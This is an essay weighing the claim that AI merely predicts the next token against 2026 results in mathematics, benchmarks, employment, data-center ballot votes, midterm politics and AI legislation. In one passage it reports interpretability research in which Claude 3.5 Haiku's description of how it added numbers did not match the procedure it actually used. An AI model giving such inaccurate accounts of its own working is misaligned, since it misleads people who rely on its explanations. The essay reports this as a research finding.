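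Companies then train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks. The model makes many attempts at each problem. A program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but it has learned which sequences of tokens tend to lead to a correct result, including some that perhaps no person ever wrote. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, argues that reinforcement learning is disproving the refrain that AI is "glorified autocomplete".

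Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to identify and interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks actually runs such tests. This may not provide much grounding, since unit tests don't teach a model about physical objects such as coconuts. But the models people use are no longer trained only on form, and anyone applying the 2020 argument to them has to explain why the additional training makes no difference.

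### What it takes to continue a sum

Suppose the text so far is "37 × 48 =". In a careful document the next number is 1776, so a model that predicts such documents well has to produce 1776. It could do this from memory, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. For six-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10^11 pairs, and writing out all their products would take several trillion tokens, as much text as an entire training set. A model that reliably multiplies six-digit numbers it has never seen together must be using some procedure. It may carry out the procedure inside the network, write out the working, or call a calculator, because the instruction to predict the next token doesn't specify a method.

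To check whether GPT-3 had memorized answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test. They found only 17, but the model got about 80 percent of such problems right. When it was wrong, it had often failed to carry a one, which is the sort of mistake people make when calculating.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. The researchers built a simplified stand-in for the model whose parts respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how those parts influenced one another on the way to an answer. They checked maps of this kind by suppressing or swapping parts in the real model and watching the output. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One approximated the sum, while the other worked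 out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method people teach.

So the model had a procedure, though not the one given in its explanation. The method has serious limits, since the stand-in misses part of what the real network does and the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding a mechanism for addition also does not show that the model understands addition or has an equally good mechanism for anything else.

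In Aftermath, Gita Jackson objected to this line of thought, writing that doing math billions of times does not make the base process any more substantial. Jackson is right about each operation, and right that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence for his claim that training probably forces models to build representations of the world. Repeating the same sum a billion times would achieve nothing, but the operations in a computer feed into each other. To multiply 37 by 48, one can work out 37 × 40 = 1480 and 37 × 8 = 296, then add them to get 1776. Each step is easier than the original problem, and the right steps in the right order solve it. Chess programs also consist of very simple operations, and they can still play well. Training changes how a model's operations connect, and we can only judge how well it has connected them by looking at the model's results.

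Jackson also proposed, as a test, that a sentient being should be able to work out that "strawberry" has three Rs, which chatbots frequently fail to do. They fail partly because a model receives tokens instead of individual letters, but it is fair to count the failures against them. A critic who does so is judging AI by its performance, however, and therefore has to count its successes as well.

Scherer went further than Jackson. He borrowed the phrase "The Bullshit Machines" from Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington, who use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean statements made without regard to whether they are true. Scherer inferred that language models inherently make errors, that agents built from them often amplify those errors, and that the models are often useless or harmful where accuracy matters. This overlooks the possibility of checking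 a model's output. A program that proposes a hundred bad proofs and one good one is very useful if another program can pick out the good one.

### The comparison with climate denial

Kagan-Kans compared this kind of inference with climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. He thought "AI just predicts the next token" misleads people in the same way as the 0.04 percent figure, and on this point the comparison is good. In both cases, people dismiss a mechanism because it sounds small, without asking what it does. Bregman made the comparison from within the left, writing that "the deniers are us". His first example was Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 had called systems like ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

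The comparison is much worse as an account of the two debates. Climate scientists have measured warming for decades and agree on its main cause, but there is no similar agreement about where AI is going that skeptics could deny. *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Carnegie Endowment analysis that sorts the participants into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited". The patient camp, which expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, includes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The commercial interests also differ, since oil companies gain when people play down climate change, while AI companies gain when people play up AI. Respected researchers share doubts about the forecasts, but people who deny results that anyone can check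 look more like those Kagan-Kans had in mind.

### The stall that n+1 predicted

In autumn 2025 the editors of n+1 predicted, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that the AI bubble would burst and that the pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". They had some reason to think so at the time. That August, Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* had described how bigger models were bringing diminishing returns, so companies had turned to refining models they had already trained, which brought real but much more focused gains.

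The refinements mattered a great deal. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Humanity's Last Exam asks very difficult questions from many disciplines. OpenAI's o1 scored under 10 percent in Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable used tools, which makes the improvement look larger, and both starting scores are some months older than the forecast.

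n+1 was wrong about AI stalling, as later results in mathematics show. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

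Although the models excel at mathematics, they still fall short of good employees. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met its standard for staff on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

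The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* takes its title from a term for this unevenness. One of its examples is a school problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, with the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. In 2025, researchers from Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the original problems. Those models are old now, and Epoch's tasks are much harder, but the pattern is similar.

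Training may partly explain why models do better at proofs than at research reports. A computer can check a proof and reward the model for it, but no program can reliably tell whether a report has found the point that matters. If this explanation is right, the models are limited less by predicting tokens than by the difficulty of grading their work.

### Whether a crash would prove the skeptics right

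Someone can accept all of this and still expect a crash. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) assumes that language models have value and asks whether they create enough to justify an industry built on enormous general-purpose models that need trillions in investment.

Scherer explains how AI companies could default on their loans even if AI eventually transforms the economy. By his figures, big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. They are borrowing a growing share of that money, and many data centers depend on loans that fall due within a few years. If a company builds a data center with a five-year loan and the customers take eight years to arrive, it defaults in the fifth year. Scherer also doubts that AI will transform the economy at all, but this part of his argument doesn't depend on that.

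Revenue figures support both sides. Bregman cited $45 billion in annualized revenue for Anthropic, which is its rate of sales in May 2026 projected over a year. That figure leaves little doubt that customers want the product, but it is only about 7 percent of the infrastructure spending that Scherer cites. Comparing one company's sales with several companies' spending is rough, but it suggests how much growth investors are counting on.

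A crash would show that they had paid too much or lent for too short a time, not that they had bought nothing. Doctorow (2023) made this distinction in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, while calling AI a bubble "full of fraud". WorldCom was also a gigantic fraud, but the fiber-optic cable from the boom it set off remained in the ground. Cryptocurrency, in his view, left behind little except a few well-trained programmers, bad digital art and "worse Austrian economics".

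The evidence does not yet show that AI has had a large effect on overall employment. In May 2026 Lichtenberg reported on studies gathered by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm which has billions invested in AI and an interest in calming fears of mass unemployment. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found no meaningful change in total employment so far. In surveys analyzed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. However, Stanford researchers found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although entry-level jobs grew where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. All these studies predate the models that proved the theorems of autumn 2026.

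## Has skepticism cost the left influence over AI?

A movement can have a lot of one kind of influence over AI and little of another. When Merchant wrote that the left was winning, he meant that public opinion was on its side. Kagan-Kans was worried about the power to decide how companies build advanced AI and what governments require of them. During 2026, the power of towns and states to refuse the data centers that AI runs on also became important.

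### What the public thinks

Americans are wary of AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling center AP-NORC reported that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought so, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in each.

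These numbers support Merchant and count against the autocomplete view. Hardly anyone who thinks a chatbot is a word-guessing toy would worry that its successors might kill everyone, though people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think unlikely. The public has similar fears about work. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, cited a Pew poll in which 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Some of them may share Doctorow's view that bosses will replace people with software that can't do the work, but most probably don't.

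Dislike of AI has not turned into trust in the left either. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports a Navigator Research poll of battleground areas in which 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, social media and AI. In the same poll, 65 percent agreed with a statement that AI executives belong to a corrupt elite, but the statement also mentioned addictive products and the manipulation of politics, so it is hard to tell which accusation people were endorsing. Alex Jacquez, who advised Sanders's 2020 campaign, told Winsor it was "a true jump ball" which party would lead on AI.

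### Voting against data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided local measures on data centers and sided against the industry on almost all of them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) puts the count at 40 of 41, citing the election reference site Ballotpedia. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) puts it at 46 of 47, based on his own tracker. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centers, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

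The margins were large. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected signatures to put the decision to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Lundry found that the wording mattered. Opponents averaged 81 percent of the vote when voters were simply asked whether they wanted data centers in their area, but 51 percent when a measure proposed a procedure, such as a public vote on any big development, without mentioning data centers. Their one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was on a procedural measure.

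These places were not typical, because such measures usually reach the ballot where people are already fighting a project. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures in total. But national polls also show opposition. According to Lundry, the CBS News exit poll found that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community.

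State governments can do much more than towns. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reported that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new construction. All three states are data center hot spots that Republicans had long governed (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Bregman had argued that a moratorium in California would send construction to Texas, but Texans have now elected Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals there too. If the governors keep their promises, companies will find it harder to move projects to another state, though they could still build in Abu Dhabi, the other destination Bregman named.

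This is real power, and people on the left have done a lot to build it, though it extends only to construction. A moratorium can slow a company down and make its computing more expensive, but it doesn't determine how the company tests its models, whom it sells them to or what happens to the workers they replace. To influence those things, opponents would have to use the threat of blocking more buildings as a bargaining tool.

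### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) named data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" as three of election night's biggest losers. He granted that most voters were thinking more about prices, corruption, the war in Iran and Donald Trump. But he called it nonsense to say that AI and data centers had not been important, and he suspected industry allies of making that claim to win back the Democrats who had just taken power.

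One of those allies, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, wrote on X that AI and data centers had the lowest ratings of the five issues in the NBC News exit poll. Merchant replied that 23 percent of voters had called them crucial, which he thought was "really high". He added that voters know how data centers, inequality and billionaires' election spending are connected.

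Kovacevich was right about the ranking. According to NBC figures that Lundry reports, another 33 percent of voters said AI and data centers had been a major factor when they chose a candidate for Congress, bringing the total to 56 percent. Government corruption scored 90 percent, the cost of living 89, the war in Iran 74 and immigration enforcement 73. Merchant was also right that more than half is a lot for an issue that barely existed in the previous election.

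But the 56 percent depends heavily on how the pollster asked. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call all of them major. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that when NBC asked people in October to name the most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centers. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording by randomly dividing 1,952 registered voters into halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent said "a lot" or "some". OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random division makes the 24-point gap good evidence that asking everyone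 "how much" inflates the answer.

Many people were also voting on issues other than AI itself. In the same survey, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and Talking Points Memo reports that 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. People can object to the noise of a data center whether they think AI is useless or expect it to take their jobs. Merchant would call all of this one fight, which is fair as a strategy, but a vote about an electricity bill is weak evidence that the voter has accepted the left's criticism of AI.

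Ten months earlier, Eric Levitz had argued against making opposition to AI a Democratic cause. Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025) responded to a Politico report in which lawmakers and operatives urged Democrats to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". Local results count against the thesis in his title, because people voted against data centers by enormous margins when they had the chance. The thesis holds up better in the national contests. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, polled 3,000 midterm voters and found that inflation and the cost of living motivated them most, though healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war also mattered.

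There is some evidence that the message did not help. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis that Merchant quotes. Reason noted that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did less to distinguish the candidates. Candidates in difficult districts may also have raised the issue more often. Neither explanation shows that the issue was winning votes.

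### The industry's money

The industry had prepared for this election through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs set up by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two Republican Senate candidates the network supported, Jon Husted in Ohio and Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost in states that usually vote Republican. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. In Los Angeles, Angela Gonzalez Torres beat a fellow Democrat, the incumbent Jimmy Gomez, partly by attacking him for accepting Leading the Future's help.

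White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals need careful reading because they combine the two industries' money. The AI funds had largely stayed out of close contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, linked the funds' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. If that is right, the backlash had its greatest effect before anyone voted, by making the industry's support a liability.

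Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors regulation, had been much more active in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million. They used $21.3 million of this to support or oppose Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember whom Kagan-Kans had interviewed. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June and said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The primary was crowded, so his defeat doesn't show that the spending caused it or that Democratic voters rejected his views on AI. Still, his defeat kept one of the few candidates who had written a law on advanced AI out of Congress.

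### What became law

The left has made many proposals, but fewer of them have become law. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in decisions about them and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that it was too broad. Two weeks earlier, he had signed SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents.

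Both bills came from Democrats. The successful one rests on a belief that skeptics reject, that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But it also applies to only a handful of companies, while the No Robo Bosses Act would have applied to a great many employers, so business opposition may explain the different outcomes better than opinions about language models do. Bracy wrote that her coalition in California had made a lot of progress toward guardrails, but she named no law it had won, so its record is little evidence either way. She said the coalition had less money than groups on the right or AI safety groups, and complained that the safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us".

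New York followed a similar path. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which also deals with severe harms from the most advanced models. Heer, citing David Dayen of The American Prospect, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had replaced the legislature's text with language preferred by technology interests that had held fundraisers for her. She signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to weaken it, so supporters of regulation got a law, but the industry had considerable influence over its contents.

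In Congress, the most ambitious proposal from the left is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. Besides the ban and the pause, it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

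On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. This is close to what Kagan-Kans feared: a Republican president and the companies agreed between themselves how to oversee advanced AI. But Republicans then controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, so readers of left-wing magazines would have had no say in the accord even if those magazines had taken AI as seriously as he wished.

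### Whether the right did better

Kagan-Kans thought the right was more alert to AI than the left, and some evidence supports him. Bracy, a critic of the right, wrote that the best argument for regulating AI she had heard came from Steve Bannon. She also noted that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had spoken about the threat to working people at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference. Later that year, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation. The strategists Winsor interviewed worried that Republicans like Hawley could outflank Democrats on AI by 2028.

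Bannon's side can also win an argument in front of a right-wing audience. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes Joe Allen, who used to cover AI for Bannon's podcast, dominating a debate with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Allen called data centers an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants". Lonsdale suggested that Chinese propaganda was driving the complaints. But earlier that day, at the same event, the right-wing writer Curtis Yarvin had said that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply", a remark similar to the left-wing quotations Kagan-Kans collected.

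Right-wing intellectuals were not united in alarm about AI either. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, a column in The American Conservative, described a growing right-wing consensus that AI doomerism is "dumb if not dastardly". Day disagreed with that consensus and with his magazine's executive director. He agreed instead with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who argues that AI systems are becoming dangerous because they act unreliably in a digital world that everything else depends on. Kagan-Kans's skeptics believe nearly the opposite, so the column does not support them, despite its headline.

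The populist right has also struggled to influence its own party on AI. Winsor noted that the most meaningful AI legislation House Republicans had advanced the previous year was an attempt to stop states from regulating the technology. Bannon may understand AI better than n+1's editors do, but so far this has not given him much control over Trump's policy.

Kagan-Kans cited a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants used AI every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic consultants. This supports Bruenig's worry that the left would abstain from a useful tool. But the survey doesn't show why Democrats used AI less. Consultants who avoid it may be worried about their clients' opinions or the quality of the work, whatever they think about whether machines understand. Despite the gap, Democrats won their largest majority in Congress for half a century a few months later,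 though AI use could still matter in a closer election.

### Whether skepticism made the difference

The public has moved toward the skeptics' position, but the timing makes it doubtful that skeptics caused the change. Bender and her colleagues had been publishing their criticisms since 2020, yet Reason describes data centers as practically a non-issue as late as 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that opinion on them went from cautiously optimistic to largely negative. The arguments had not changed much in the meantime, but electricity bills had risen and data centers had appeared in people's towns. Merchant and Bracy both partly credited AI executives, whose way of talking Bracy called "almost comically villainous".

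Opposition among Republicans also counts against any explanation based mainly on left-wing magazines. In the polling, 62 percent of Republican voters opposed a local data center, and few of them can have got the idea from a magazine like The New York Review of Books. Left-wing organizers may have done more than left-wing writers to build opposition to data centers, since petitions and council meetings need people to run them. But organizers can argue that a data center will raise electricity bills without relying on a theory of language.

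The charge that skepticism has cost the left influence is just as hard to prove. Kagan-Kans argued that people who think AI is a bubble see no need to regulate it. Heer is a clear counterexample. He wrote in The Nation, one of the magazines Kagan-Kans criticized, that there were good reasons to think AI was a bubble. In the same article, he attacked Democratic leaders for failing to regulate it and blamed their closeness to the industry. Winsor asked five Democratic pollsters and strategists why the party was so slow to confront technology companies, and they blamed big money, timid leaders, short-term campaign incentives and neoliberal economic instincts. Disbelief in AI's abilities was not among the causes he reported. Democratic strategists should know what is holding their own party back, though they are not the best judges of socialist magazines.

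The politicians who act on advanced AI mostly hold the opposite view from the skeptics. Smith wrote on 10 September 2026 that Democrats were increasingly aligned behind more government intervention, and that a resignation from Anthropic the day before had fueled the calls for regulation. Jacob Coxon had resigned over extinction risk. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would be pointless unless somebody might build it. Wiener and Bores wrote their laws for models that could do great damage. Winsor found party leaders still reluctant that week, so the shift was far from complete, but the people pushing for it were worried about powerful AI.

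Elected Democrats took AI seriously while many left-wing writers did not, which suggests that the writers had less influence over them than Kagan-Kans feared. The left may instead have lost what those writers could have contributed. Casar's narrower ban, for instance, would require Congress to decide how much of the work of building a new model an AI may do, how inspectors would find out, and what to do about a company that breaks the rule abroad. Bender and Hanna's questions about who profits from automation are useful for a hearing on welfare software or facial recognition, but much less useful for drafting that bill. The people who know most about AI's role in building new models work for the companies the bill would restrain.
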